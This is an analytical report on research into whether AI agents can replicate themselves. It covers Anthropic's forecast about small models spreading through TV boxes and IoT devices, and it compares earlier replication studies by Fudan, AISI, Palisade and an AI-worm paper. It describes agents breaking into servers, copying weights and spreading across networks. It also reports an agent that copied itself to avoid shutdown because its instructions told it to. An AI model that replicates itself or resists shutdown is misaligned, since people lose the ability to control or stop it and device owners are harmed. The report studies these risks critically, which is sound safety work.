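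Slashdot's *Anthropic Warns Small AI Models Could Self-Replicate Through IoT Devices* (2026), which reproduces part of a report from the technology site Ars Technica, defines getting inference running as loading the weights and being able to generate output. This is a modest standard, because an installation counts as a success however slowly the model runs.

The agent still had to solve compatibility problems, which 量子位 says can take even programmers hours. It did so by reading the error messages and writing its own scripts.

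This is good evidence that a small model can adapt to different machines, but weaker evidence about TV boxes. Hobbyists often run models on Macs and gaming PCs, so instructions for those machines are plentiful online, and the agent's model had probably seen many of them in training. An RTX 4090 also has 24 GB of memory, six times as much as one of the TV boxes. The researchers chose the nine types, so eight out of nine is not an estimate of the share of the world's devices on which a small model could do this.

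The score also doesn't measure how reliable the agent was. In the test with inherited notes, which used the same model, only 45% of installation attempts succeeded in the first generation. The two figures are compatible if the agent could eventually get a model running on most types of hardware but failed in many attempts.

### Notes from earlier attempts

When an agent failed or got stuck, the researchers' software started a new one with what its predecessor had left behind. 爱范儿 describes this as code, the software already set up for the job, and short notes on what earlier agents had tried and what had not worked. The researchers ran six generations. The success rate rose from 45% in the first to between 61% and 84% in the later ones, although the model's weights did not change.

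Nolan reports that success rose to "as high as 84%", which is accurate but describes only the best generation. The success rate was 45% in the first generation and ranged from 61% to 84% in later ones. None of the press accounts gives the number of attempts in each generation, so the difference between 61% and 84% may be due to chance.

量子位 likens the process to Lamarckian evolution, the discarded theory that animals pass on traits they acquire during their lives, and imagines the whole population learning from every hijacked appliance. The experiment does not support that much, because a successor that inherits a half-finished installation may succeed by finishing it, without learning anything from the notes. Inheriting unfinished work would help a replicator that keeps trying on one device. It would help much less if the next device was of a different kind, because the replicator could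 take only its code and notes there. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have to give some agents only the notes and others only the unfinished work.

Whatever its cause, the improvement would matter most where attempts are slow. At a success rate of 45%, an agent needs an average of 2.2 attempts for each working installation, compared with 1.6 at 61% and 1.2 at 84%. On a fast computer, the difference is a few minutes or hours. On a group of TV boxes, where one installation could take days, going from 45% to 84% would nearly halve the time between copies.

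### Advice from a stronger model

The researchers also let Qwen3.5-9B consult Claude Opus 4.8, one of Anthropic's larger models, when it got stuck. 爱范儿 and 量子位 both report that this didn't help because the small model often did not know what to ask.

The failure suggests that part of the small model's difficulty was working out what had gone wrong. An adviser can supply missing knowledge only if the model asks a question that describes the problem. A new agent receives its predecessor's notes even if it doesn't understand what it needs, which may be why the notes helped and the adviser did not. The inherited environment could also explain some of the difference.

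Gomenyuk (2026), in *Самореплицирующийся ИИ-червь от Anthropic заразил и использовал умные устройства*, an article for the Russian science site N+1, adds that the trouble with asking for help persisted after training. This detail is doubtful because Gomenyuk attributes the trouble to GLM-5.2, which the article also mistakenly places on the TV boxes.

Even a working adviser would have had a drawback for a replicator, since Anthropic could have cut off its access to Claude. It matters more for the forecast that the small model could not make up for its own weaknesses with a larger model's help.

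### The whole sequence on eight devices

For the full test, the researchers built a closed network of eight cloud computers that behaved like Android devices. They put an agent on one and told it to find the others, copy itself to them and set up a working model on each. According to 量子位, once the model on a device passed a check, the next generation of the agent started there and searched for more devices.

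GLM-5.2 reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. Smaller models could do individual steps but made mistakes when combining them, according to Zhou and Freeman.

爱范儿 includes an image from the research with a caption about replication across 17 imitation devices. This was presumably a separate demonstration, since Nolan, Saxton, 量子位 and, in its main text, 爱范儿 all report eight devices for the five trials.

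The eight-device test covered every stage, but the devices varied little. According to 量子位, they ran an emulator based on a single version of Android. This made the task easier than the number of devices suggests, because once an agent had found a way to install the model on one device, much the same procedure should have worked on the rest. The hardware test used more varied devices but covered only one stage. A model replicating among real appliances would have to complete every stage on varied devices.

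Zhou and Freeman's phrase "GLM-5.2 and stronger models" implies that other models also completed the sequence, but their summary doesn't name them. These must have been closed models, most likely including Anthropic's own, because GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model tested that completed it, according to Nolan and a figure caption reproduced by Gomenyuk. There were many candidates by October 2026, since CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found GLM-5.2 similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025. The press accounts give the number of trials only for GLM-5.2, so readers can assess only that model's result.

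### Did GLM-5.2 replicate itself?

According to 量子位 and the caption in Gomenyuk's article, GLM-5.2 installed Llama3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2024. GLM-5.2 did not copy its own weights and stayed on its separate server.

The installed model almost certainly did not direct the next step either. Llama3.1-8B would have had to do the spreading from the second device onward, and the small models in this test could not do that. GLM-5.2 must have kept making the decisions for each new generation, while the Llama copies did little more than show that they worked. Turning off the server that ran GLM-5.2 would have stopped the spread, however many devices already had a working model.

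GLM-5.2 carried out the steps of replication with a much weaker model as a stand-in for itself. This was not self-replication in the strict sense, because the copies it left behind were of a different model that could not continue the process.

Using a stand-in is sensible because, when every agent has to install the same model, differences in the results come from the agents and not from the size of their own files. Weights are only data, so an agent that can transfer and run one 8-billion-parameter model can probably do the same with another of similar size. In the hardware test, Qwen3.5-9B also installed Llama3.1-8B rather than itself. The two models are nearly the same size, so Qwen3.5-9B's score is a fair guide to how often it could have installed itself.

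Still, the substitution made the job easier in two ways. Developers have had two years to make Llama3.1-8B run almost anywhere, while a newer model often needs a newer version of the inference software, which may not yet support every kind of machine. More important, an agent needs memory for the growing record of its actions and their results, as well as for its weights. A model that only has to answer a short check needs very little memory beyond its weights. A device can therefore pass the check with Llama3.1-8B and still be unable to run a model of that size as an agent.

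The substitution leaves out the main obstacle for GLM-5.2, its size. If a model with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do what GLM-5.2 did in this test, it could copy itself, though it would still have to split itself across several cheap devices.

The Qwen agents that Air and colleagues tested copied their own weights, which is closer to self-replication in the strict sense than anything the models did in Anthropic's eight-device test. But the Qwen agents had much better hardware.

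### Why joined steps are harder

Small models failed to combine steps they could do separately, partly because the chances of success at each stage multiply if failures are independent. Spreading from one device to seven others takes seven successful copies, or 28 stages in all, so an agent with only one try at each stage is far less likely to succeed than if it had to make a single copy.

| Success at each stage | One copy (4 stages) | Seven copies without a failure (28 stages) |
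|---|---|---|
| 80% | 41% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 66% | 5% |
| 95% | 81% | 24% |
| 99% | 96% | 75% |

The last column shows how a model can look competent and still achieve almost nothing over a long sequence. Raising the success rate at each stage from 80% to 95% doubles the chance of making one copy, but it raises the chance of making seven in a row more than a hundredfold. Small models could therefore fail a test of the whole sequence almost every time until shortly before they started to succeed, so their failures in October do not show that they were far from succeeding.

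A single weak stage has a similar effect. An agent that did everything else perfectly but installed the model only 45% of the time, as Qwen3.5-9B did in its first generation, would make seven copies in a row in 0.4% of trials. With an 84% success rate at installation, the best in the later generations, it would do so in 30%. This is only an illustration, because the 45% and 84% come from a different test, but it shows why installation was worth testing separately.

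Real agents can try again after failing. An agent that completes one copy in 41% of attempts would succeed on a given device more than 97% of the time if it had seven independent attempts. In its five trials, GLM-5.2 reached 34 of the 35 devices other than those where the researchers planted it, which is also 97%. It may have succeeded more than 99% of the time at each stage, or it may have failed often and retried. The number of devices reached doesn't show which. The difference would matter outside the laboratory, because failed attempts take time and may attract attention.

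Multiplying the results for separate steps is also accurate only if each step is equally hard alone and in sequence, which usually isn't true. When researchers test a step separately, they give the agent a clean starting point. In a sequence, the agent starts each step from whatever state the previous one left, including mistakes it may not have noticed. For example, it might install a version of the software that passes a quick check and fails only when the next generation tries to use it. It also has to remember what it has done and pass on the right information. Because of such errors, a model does worse on the whole sequence than its results on the separate steps would predict. This is consistent with Zhou and Freeman's remark that small models go wrong when putting the steps together.

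### How much five trials can show

If a trial counts as a success only when the agent reaches all eight devices, GLM-5.2 succeeded in four out of five, or 80%. With so few trials, that result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 28% to 99% (the 95% confidence interval).

The range is wide, but it excludes very low success rates. A model that completed the sequence in only one trial in 20, on average, would almost never do so in four trials out of five. GLM-5.2's one failure was also a near miss, ending with seven of the eight devices. Chance is therefore not a plausible explanation of its success under the test's conditions.

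The 35 devices are better thought of as five long tests, one per trial, because the devices within a trial were not independent. They resembled each other, and a successful agent could reuse what had worked before. Success on 34 out of 35 devices therefore looks like a more precise result than it is.

The uncertainty also affects the forecast, because this result is the level small models are expected to reach by the end of 2026. A small model with a true success rate of only 50% would complete at least four out of five trials 19% of the time, and might seem to have caught up. If its true rate were 80%, it would complete three or fewer 26% of the time, and might seem to have fallen short. Researchers would need to run both models many more times to say with confidence that a small model had matched GLM-5.2.

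### Kurtzer's objections

Gregory Kurtzer, in comments on X that Nolan quotes, criticized the design of the experiment. He noted that the researchers' own testing software launched the agents, that the agents had explicit instructions to spread, and that access to the target machines was "deliberately left unauthenticated", so it required no password. He concluded that the experiment was set up to succeed and still "failed to demonstrate the headline".

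That GLM-5.2 was told to spread is the least damaging of these points, because Zhou and Freeman were testing whether it could replicate, not whether it would do so without being told. Kurtzer's point is mainly useful for correcting readers who took the experiment as a sign that models want to escape.

The missing password is more important, because it largely removed the second of the four stages, in which a model gains the ability to run programs on a device. Reuters wrote only that the researchers had removed some security steps. Saxton wrote more bluntly that they left a way in open, "and the model spread through it."

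Zhou and Freeman say that the lack of authentication makes their results an upper bound, meaning that GLM-5.2 should do no better against devices with a login than it did against devices without one. But its success rate against real devices could be much lower. If GLM-5.2 could get past the protection on only one real device in 100, its 80% in the test would still be a correct upper bound. The bound also holds only for the same agent. Better scaffolding or more time could raise the success rate, as AISI found with agents for software engineering.

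One can reasonably defend testing devices without a password, since many real appliances have hardly any more protection. The Mirai botnet of 2016 took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and similar devices by trying the manufacturers' default usernames and passwords, and Gomenyuk notes that some owners still never change them. Getting into such devices takes no intelligence, and the hard part for a weight-based replicator would be what it has to do next. The researchers could concentrate on that part because they left the devices open.

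量子位 adds that AI models had already found and exploited weaknesses in established security benchmarks. This is weaker support for the forecast, because strong results by large models don't show that a model of 30 billion parameters or fewer could do the same. The Palisade tests are more relevant. Their targets had deliberate flaws that an agent had to find and exploit, and a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model completed the break-in and installation in a third of its attempts. At least one small model can therefore break into a poorly protected machine, though not reliably. Anthropic's own test neither confirms nor contradicts this.

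Kurtzer's remark about the software that launched the agents matters little if it refers only to the first agent, because someone has to start any worm. If the researchers' software also started each new generation, it did part of the last stage, in which a new copy carries on from the device. The test might still be fair if that software was copied to each device with the agent, since an agent has to copy its harness, and it is not unusual for a worm to include a short program that starts the next copy. If the software stayed outside the network and managed the process from there, that would be a serious weakness in the test. The agents certainly depended on an outside server for their decisions, and to that extent Kurtzer is right that the spread was not self-sustaining.

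Anthropic's title refers to replication without access to a data centre, but the eight "devices" were cloud computers in a data centre, and the model in charge ran on a server. The researchers did not show the complete loop on real TV boxes, as 爱范儿 observes. The Ars Technica report reproduced by Slashdot says that the experiment revealed significant challenges and that the finding is "necessarily tempered".

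But Kurtzer goes too far if he means that the experiment demonstrated nothing. Even with the devices left open, GLM-5.2 had to install the model, fix the errors and keep the process going from one device to the next. Smaller models failed with the same open devices and the same instructions, which would not have happened if the experiment had simply been engineered to succeed. The difference between GLM-5.2 and the smaller models is a real finding about ability, and the forecast depends on it.

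Zhou and Freeman describe the results as signs of life and compare them to coding agents in early 2024, which failed at most realistic programming tasks and then improved rapidly. The comparison fairly describes an ability that works only under easy conditions, but it is not evidence that replication will improve as fast. Coding agents could practise on millions of programming problems whose answers a computer could check, and companies spent heavily on improving them because customers would pay for the results. Few companies would openly train a model to spread across other people's TV boxes, although general skill at installing and repairing software would help with both coding and replication.

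## What had earlier tests of AI replication found?

For nearly three years before Anthropic published its forecast, researchers had been testing whether AI models could replicate. The models' success rates ranged from 0% to 90%, mostly because some tests left much more of the work to the model than others.

### The first tasks, in 2023

Kinniment and colleagues built four agents from GPT-4 and Claude and tested each on 12 tasks related to autonomous replication and adaptation. The tasks ranged from finding a password in a computer's files to installing an open-weight model on a rented server. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. They often made a plausible plan and carried out many of its steps, but failed when something went wrong. In one task, an agent took more than a hundred actions trying to deceive a student who had agreed to take part, but it had researched a different person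 with the same name.

The researchers gave the agents accounts for most of the tasks, because agents often failed to open their own. They also thought the tasks the agents failed were considerably easier than replicating in the real world, so they concluded that the agents were far from being able to replicate there. But they warned that their tests could not rule out real-world replication by the next generation of models.

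### The Fudan studies

A year later, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) that two open-weight models could copy themselves. They gave each model ten trials. Llama3.1-70B succeeded in five and Qwen2.5-72B in nine, but with so few trials the difference could be due to chance.

The task was to set up a second running copy on the same computer. Each agent began with its weights and all its software in one folder, on a machine that was already running the model and had eight data-centre GPUs and room for two copies. It did not have to find or get into another device. Llama still failed to work out how to replicate in three of its trials. In one, it didn't realise that the copy needed its own running model. In another failed trial, an agent shut down its own model while trying to clear a suspected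 software conflict.

The paper also describes an agent that copied itself to avoid being shut down. The researchers had added code that told the agent to replicate when a shutdown signal arrived, so it was following an instruction.

*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes the group's next test, which was harder and covered 32 models. Each agent had to log in to a service that gave it a separate virtual machine, move its files there, install missing software and start both the model and the agent program. A trial succeeded if the copy answered a greeting. Eleven models succeeded at least once in ten trials. Qwen2.5-32B succeeded seven times, and Qwen2.5-14B, which can run on a personal computer, succeeded three times.

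"At least once in ten trials" is a generous standard, because a model that succeeds in only 7% of its attempts has an even chance of meeting it. All 11 models could therefore replicate at least sometimes under these conditions, but some may not be able to do so reliably.

Copying files with prepared tools is a modest feat, and even an ordinary computer worm can copy itself. The researchers provided the login details, and the folder contained ready-made scripts for starting the model. An agent that can copy a folder to a machine it already has access to is not yet hard to stop, which is a good reason to reject the term "red line" in the first paper's title.

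The test did measure a real ability, however. The other 21 models had the same kind of help and never succeeded. Success had a correlation of 0.69 with a model's score on LiveBench, a public test of general ability. Llama3.3-70B completed 32% more of the intermediate steps than Llama3.1-70B, a model of the same size released five months earlier. Llama3.1-8B, which GLM-5.2 installed in Anthropic's eight-device test, completed only about a fifth as many steps as Llama3.3-70B. This supports the view that the copies in Anthropic's test could not have continued the process themselves.

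The Fudan results seemed to contradict those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had found that their own, stronger models could do only a few of the tasks involved in replication. Pan and colleagues suspected that the companies' scaffolds had not brought out the models' full ability, but could not confirm this because the companies had not published enough detail. The tasks also differed. OpenAI and DeepMind mostly tested separate skills and had their agents install a small open model as a stand-in, whereas the Fudan agents copied themselves.

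### RepliBench

The UK's AISI published RepliBench in 2025. Its 86 tasks, grouped into 20 families, cover AISI's four components of replication (resources, weights, deployment and persistence). AISI tested five frontier models and concluded that they did not then pose a credible threat of self-replication, though they succeeded at many of the parts and were improving quickly.

The models could rent computers from cloud companies, write programs that spread themselves, and copy out weights that had only simple protection. They struggled to pass the identity checks that financial and other services require of new customers, and to set up agents that kept running reliably. A replicator on hijacked TV boxes would not have to pass identity checks, so AISI's reassuring conclusion applied less fully to the kind of replicator that Anthropic later described.

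The best of the five, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 families, and on the hardest versions of 9 families. Each score is the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, a standard as generous as the one behind the Fudan count of 11 models.

Later models did much better. Air and colleagues cite a rise from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025 in AISI's measure of replication ability. The measure scores separate tasks, so a 60% score does not mean a 60% chance of replicating.

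### Palisade's tests

In the Palisade study of May 2026, an agent started on one server and had to find a flaw in a web application on another, use it to gain control of that server, and set up a copied model there that answered requests.

| Model doing the work | Model it copied | Success rate without refusals | Success rate if refusals count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 81% (29 of 36) | 72% |
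| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 33% (12 of 36) | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% (16 of 48) | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Itself | 19% (9 of 47) | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Itself | 13% (4 of 31) | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Itself | 0% (0 of 25) | 0% |

Claude and GPT copied Qwen's weights rather than their own, so their results show how well they could break in and install a model, but not whether they could escape from their developers' servers. Air and colleagues included Claude and GPT partly to estimate what open-weight models might achieve once they caught up.

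The researchers also tested Qwen3.5-122B-A10B at three points in a chain of machines. It succeeded in 19% of runs against the first target, 9% against the second and 6% against the third. Runs against the second and third targets started from a copy that an earlier run had successfully set up. An agent with one attempt at each target would therefore complete all three in about 0.1% of cases, if these rates applied throughout.

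In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B completed a chain of three copies on rented servers in four countries in 2 hours and 41 minutes. At a success rate of 33% per copy, three successes in a row would happen about 4% of the time. The demonstration proves that a 27-billion-parameter model can do this, but a single successful run doesn't show how often it would succeed.

The best models usually stood out by producing more working copies after breaking into the target, rather than by breaking in more often. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, gained full control of the target in all 36 of its runs but produced only two working copies. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, gained control in 35 of 36 runs and produced 29 copies. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B produced 9 working copies from 30 successful break-ins, while Qwen3.6-27B produced 16 from 28. These results support Anthropic's decision to test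 installation separately, although not every installation failed because the model lacked skill. In many runs, the transfer took too long or the agent's record of its work grew too long for the model to read.

Air and colleagues write that Qwen3.6-27B already "matches" GPT-5.4, since both succeeded in a third of their runs. The comparison is less reliable than the identical percentages suggest. GPT-5.4 used a different harness and had to move a much larger model, with about 119 GB of weights. It also did the whole job in one session, whereas the Qwen agent handed the installation to a second agent that started afresh. With so few runs, the true rates could also be anywhere from about 20% to 50%.

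### How soft were the targets?

Critics mainly objected that the targets were unusually easy. Landymore's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly, who compared such test environments to "soft jelly". O'Reilly thought the research was valuable, and probably the first to show a model exploiting flaws to copy itself to a new server, but he expected far less alarming results in a company network with even moderate monitoring. Experts who spoke to Live Science worried more about criminals using agents to automate known attacks than about models spreading on their own.

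Air and colleagues acknowledge in their paper that each target had one simple flaw and no defences, and kept login details where a real application rarely would. The prompt named the target, so the agent did not have to search the internet for a vulnerable machine. The target also needed a powerful GPU, which few servers on the internet have. Air and colleagues suspect that finding suitable servers would be the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

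The 33% success rate for Qwen3.6-27B therefore applies only when someone has already found the agent a vulnerable, suitable machine. The rate for machines picked at random would be far lower. Air and colleagues reply that their main contribution concerns what happens after the break-in. The criticism applies less to that stage, because installing and starting a large model takes much the same work whether the machine was easy or hard to break into.

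O'Reilly also thought that a company would notice 100 GB crossing its network for every copy. This objection is strong for the 122-billion-parameter model but weaker for small models, which take up about 15 GB or less at 4 bits per parameter. Nobody monitors most home networks for large transfers, but those networks also have few machines like the ones in Palisade's tests.

### A worm on a simulated company network

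Zhou and Freeman cite only one study as prior work on AI worms, a June 2026 paper by Guan and colleagues. The researchers released an experimental worm on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that represented a company's servers, workstations and IoT devices. They had planted at least one flaw in each machine, and none of the machines had active defences. On average across 15 seven-day runs, the worm gained full control of 23.1 machines and spread to 20.4, or 62% of the network. Its longest chains reached seven generations.

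Much of this success came from retrying. A worm that failed on a machine could try again later, often from a different copy. Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, multiplied the worm's approximate success rates at finding a flaw, exploiting it and starting a copy to get about 37% for a complete attempt, in his newsletter *Import AI 467*. If every attempt on every machine had an independent 37% chance, ten attempts per machine would have reached 99% of the network. But the worm's spread slowed as it ran out of easy machines, which suggests that some were much harder than others and that retrying could not fully make up for this.

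The worm also had a great deal of help. On its own, the model kept making errors when it installed the software the worm needed. The researchers then gave it purpose-built tools for the routine parts, so it had to step in only when these failed. With the tools, it started a working copy on 88% of the machines it had taken over. That figure measures the model and the tools together, so it is weak evidence of how well the model could have managed alone.

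In the main experiment, most copies of the worm contained only the agent program and not the model. Only 5 of the 33 machines represented computers with GPUs, and to save hardware the researchers ran the model for the whole network on a shared set of their own GPUs. In a separate test, the worm succeeded in setting up the model on a new GPU machine in about 69% of 32 attempts.

Zhou and Freeman summarise the study as showing that agents can scan a network, exploit a flaw and copy model weights to another machine "across a GPU cluster". That description fits the separate test better than the experiment that produced the 62% figure. The IoT devices in the simulated network never ran a model, but Anthropic's forecast depends on such devices running one.

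Guan and colleagues argue that small models are weak because they lack detailed technical knowledge, though they can often reason well enough to choose a sensible next step. The researchers' software supplied this knowledge as the situation required. For example, a database error would prompt the software to add guidance about databases. When the researchers added advisories on three flaws disclosed after the model's training, the agent gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts.

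This may help explain Anthropic's finding that a small model gained nothing from being able to consult Claude because it often could not formulate a useful question. The worm's model received guidance automatically. If that accounts for the difference, better software could make existing small models considerably better at replicating without changing their weights.

### What the tests show about small models

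Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer had made complete copies of themselves before October 2026. Qwen2.5-14B did so in three of ten trials at Fudan, and Qwen3.6-27B did so in a third of its runs at Palisade. The model in the worm study may also have been small by Anthropic's definition, but Guan and colleagues withheld its name and size. They say only that it was an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on an 80 GB GPU. Such a GPU could hold 40 billion parameters at 16 bits each, or well over 100 billion at 4 bits.

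These successes do not necessarily contradict Zhou and Freeman's statement that small models still make mistakes when they combine the steps of replication, because a small model can replicate occasionally in one test and fail to complete another. Palisade's 33% is the chance of making one copy, while filling all eight devices in Anthropic's test took seven copies. An agent that succeeded a third of the time and never retried would make seven copies in a row in about one trial in 2,000. The tests also used different harnesses, instructions and hardware.

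In the Fudan and Palisade tests, the copies ran on data-centre GPUs with 80 GB of memory, 20 times as much as one of Anthropic's TV boxes has. Air and colleagues note that the smaller Qwen models should also fit on a high-end consumer graphics card, which would extend their results to gaming computers but not to TV boxes or smart ovens.

Palisade's best small model, Qwen3.6-27B, would also be a poor choice for cheap devices because it uses all 27 billion of its parameters for every token. The Gemma model that Anthropic ran on 15 TV boxes uses about 4 billion, and it produced only one token every two and a half seconds. Qwen3.6-27B would need nearly seven times as much calculation per token. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B uses only about 3 billion parameters per token and would suit the boxes better, but it is slightly over Anthropic's size limit and replicated in just 13% of runs. None of the earlier studies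 shows a model that replicates well and is fast enough to do so on very cheap hardware.

### Why the success rates do not form a trend

In the three tests of self-copying, the best result for an open-weight model was 90% in 2024, 70% in 2025 and 33% in 2026. The researchers left more of the work to the agents each time, so the decline doesn't show that models were getting worse at replication.

| Study | Help that the agents had | What the result measures | Result |
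|---|---|---|---|
| Kinniment and colleagues, 2023 | Accounts for most tasks | Separate tasks completed | Only the easiest of 12 |
| Pan and colleagues, 2024 | A machine already running the model | Trials that produced a copy | 50% and 90% |
| Pan and colleagues, 2025 | Login details and start-up scripts | Models that made a copy at least once in ten trials | 11 of 32 |
| AISI, 2025 | A separate starting point for each task | Task families where the best model scored over 50%, with ten attempts | 15 of 20 |
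| Air and colleagues, 2026 | A named target with one easy flaw | Runs in which Qwen3.6-27B made a copy | 33% |
| Guan and colleagues, 2026 | Purpose-built tools and shared GPUs | Share of a network reached in a week | 62% |

The last two tests differed in difficulty and in what they measured. Air and colleagues measured how often an agent succeeded in one run, while Guan and colleagues measured how far a growing number of copies spread when they could keep trying for a week. The 62% therefore does not mean that replication had become twice as reliable between May and June.

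Comparisons within a single study are more informative because the task stays the same. In Palisade's tests, Claude's success rate rose within nine months from 6% with Opus 4 to 16% with Opus 4.5 and 81% with Opus 4.6. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never succeeded, while GPT-5.4 succeeded in a third of its attempts. These large gains came from closed models that are far too big to run on household devices.

Among open-weight models close to the size in Anthropic's forecast, the best comparison is between Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and its same-size successor, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The older model made no copies in 25 runs, and the newer one made four in 31. If the two were equally capable, all four successes would still come from the newer model about 9% of the time, so this difference alone is weak evidence of progress. The newer model was clearly better at getting into the target, succeeding in 81% of runs compared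 with 36% for the older model.

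## How did Anthropic arrive at the end of 2026, and does the reasoning hold?

According to Nolan, Zhou and Freeman reached their date by tracking how quickly small, freely available models had improved and extending that trend to estimate when one could match GLM-5.2. The forecast would come true with the first small model to reach that level, even if all the others stayed far below it.

### From a trend to a date

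This kind of extrapolation starts with each small model's score and release date. The forecaster draws a line through the best scores and extends it to find the date when it reaches the larger model's score. The result depends heavily on which score and period the forecaster chooses.

The score matters because the smaller open-weight models in Anthropic's eight-device test never completed the whole sequence, so their completion counts are all zero and show no trend to extrapolate. A forecaster therefore needs a measure that separates near misses from clear failures, such as the number of steps a model completes or its result on a general test of ability. Using any such measure requires the extra assumption that a small model with GLM-5.2's score could also do what GLM-5.2 did.

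For frontier models, the measured rate of progress depends heavily on the period chosen. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in March 2024 Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take people about four minutes. A year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 could complete tasks of about an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks. Task length therefore doubled every 2.7 months in the first year and every four months in the second. In an earlier trend, it doubled every seven months.

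In March 2026, a prediction of when a model would manage a 40-hour task would have depended on the pace of progress assumed. The wait would be about five months at the first year's pace, seven months at the second year's, and a year on the earlier trend, so the predicted date would range from August 2026 to March 2027. Zhou and Freeman's target was much closer, so a similar disagreement about the pace would move their date by less, but could easily push it past 31 December.

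Progress also comes in jumps, because the record for the best small model doesn't change until somebody releases a better one. A fitted line smooths over these jumps. This matters little over several years, but only 80 days remained when the post appeared. Developers usually need months to train and test a model, so any small model that could meet the deadline was probably already in development. Its release in December or February would depend on a company's schedule, which a trend line can't predict, so the forecast date could hardly be more than a rough estimate. The Dispute Index reports that Zhou and Freeman described it that way.

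### GLM-5.2 as the yardstick

*GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* (Lambert, 2026) describes Z.ai, GLM-5.2's developer, as one of the two Chinese companies with the strongest reputations for open-weight models. Z.ai released the model to paying subscribers on 13 June 2026. Lambert considered it a step change for agents built on open models, although its version number suggested a minor update to GLM-5.1, and wrote that it had crossed a threshold he had been watching for.

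Test results supported this view. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) ranks models on its Intelligence Index, a composite of nine evaluations of economically useful tasks (*Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, DeepLearning.AI). Among open-weight models, GLM-5.2 scored 51, ahead of MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 44 and Kimi K2.6 at 43, according to results quoted by the software and AI blogger Willison. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 about level with GPT-5.2, a closed model from the previous December.

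These results make GLM-5.2 a high standard for small models to meet. When GLM-5.2 came out, no other open-weight model of any size scored above 44, so the best small model must have been at least seven points behind. To catch up by the end of the year, small models also had to pass every other large open-weight model of June 2026.

GLM-5.2 scored 51 when Artificial Analysis ran it at its maximum reasoning setting, where it wrote 43,000 tokens per task, compared with 26,000 for GLM-5.1 and 24,000 for MiniMax-M3. Part of its lead may therefore have come from working longer on each problem. Small models can improve in the same way, and one that wrote as much as GLM-5.2 could match it on a test server. But it could lose most of that benefit on the cheap devices in the forecast, because at the 0.39 tokens per second that Anthropic measured on its TV boxes, 43,000 tokens would take almost 31 hours.

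### The lag that the forecast requires

The forecast requires the best small model to trail GLM-5.2 by no more than 201 days, or about six and a half months, the time from 13 June to 31 December.

Zhou and Freeman's results suggest a lower limit on the lag too. On 12 October, four months after GLM-5.2 came out, they wrote that small models still made mistakes when they put the steps together. Unless they had overlooked a better small model, the lag was already more than four months. Their forecast therefore implies a lag of between 4 and 6.5 months.

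| Lag behind GLM-5.2 | Approximate lag behind GPT-5.2 | Small model reaches the level |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 10 months | Mid-October 2026 |
| 6.5 months | 12.5 months | End of December 2026 |
| 9 months | 15 months | Mid-March 2027 |
| 12 months | 18 months | Mid-June 2027 |

The middle column uses CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 was about as capable as a closed model from six months earlier. If that is right, a small model that matched GLM-5.2 at the end of December would be a little over a year behind the closed model. The forecast then sounds less bold, because it requires a model that fits on a few cheap devices to do what one of the best models in the world could do about a year before.

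The table also shows that a small change in the lag would make the forecast miss its date. A nine-month lag is only two and a half months longer than the forecast allows, and Zhou and Freeman would still be right that small models were months away from this level. Anyone deciding how soon to secure a network would probably do the same thing whether small models reached that level in December or March.

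### How fast small models catch up

The Palisade tests are the most direct evidence because they measured replication itself. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded more often than Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, so by this measure, a small model had overtaken some of the previous year's leading closed models by May 2026. If a small model trails GPT-5.2 by 12 months, it would reach GLM-5.2's level in December 2026, which agrees with Anthropic's date.

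However, the comparison favors the small model, because the Claude and GPT agents had to install a much larger one. Closed models were also improving very fast at this task, so the lag depends heavily on which one a forecaster picks for the comparison. A small model that has overtaken Opus 4 may still be far behind Opus 4.6, which was released only nine months later.

Another way to estimate the lag is from how quickly developers fit the same ability into fewer parameters. If the number of parameters needed for a given level of ability halves every *h* months, a 30-billion-parameter model will match today's model with *N* billion parameters in *h* × log₂(*N*/30) months. Matching a model with 300 billion parameters, ten times the limit, takes 3.3 halvings. To do that in six and a half months, developers would have to halve the number about every two months. For a model 20 times the limit,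 they would have to halve it about every month and a half.

Google came close to the slower of these rates with its Gemma 4 models. A 12-billion-parameter version nearly matched the benchmark results of a 26-billion-parameter version released two months earlier. But this was a single step between two models from the same company, and Google may have developed both at the same time. The larger model also uses only about 4 billion of its parameters for each token, so its total parameter count overstates its effective size. Developers probably couldn't repeat this step every two months. If it took four months to halve the number of parameters needed for the same performance, a 30-billion-parameter model at the end of December would match a June model with about 93 billion parameters. GLM-5.2 requires powerful hardware and is probably much larger than that.

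The end of 2026 looks early by this calculation but reasonable by the Palisade comparison. The Palisade comparison deserves more weight because it concerns the task in the forecast and doesn't assume a steady rate of shrinkage, though it rests on one small model in one test.

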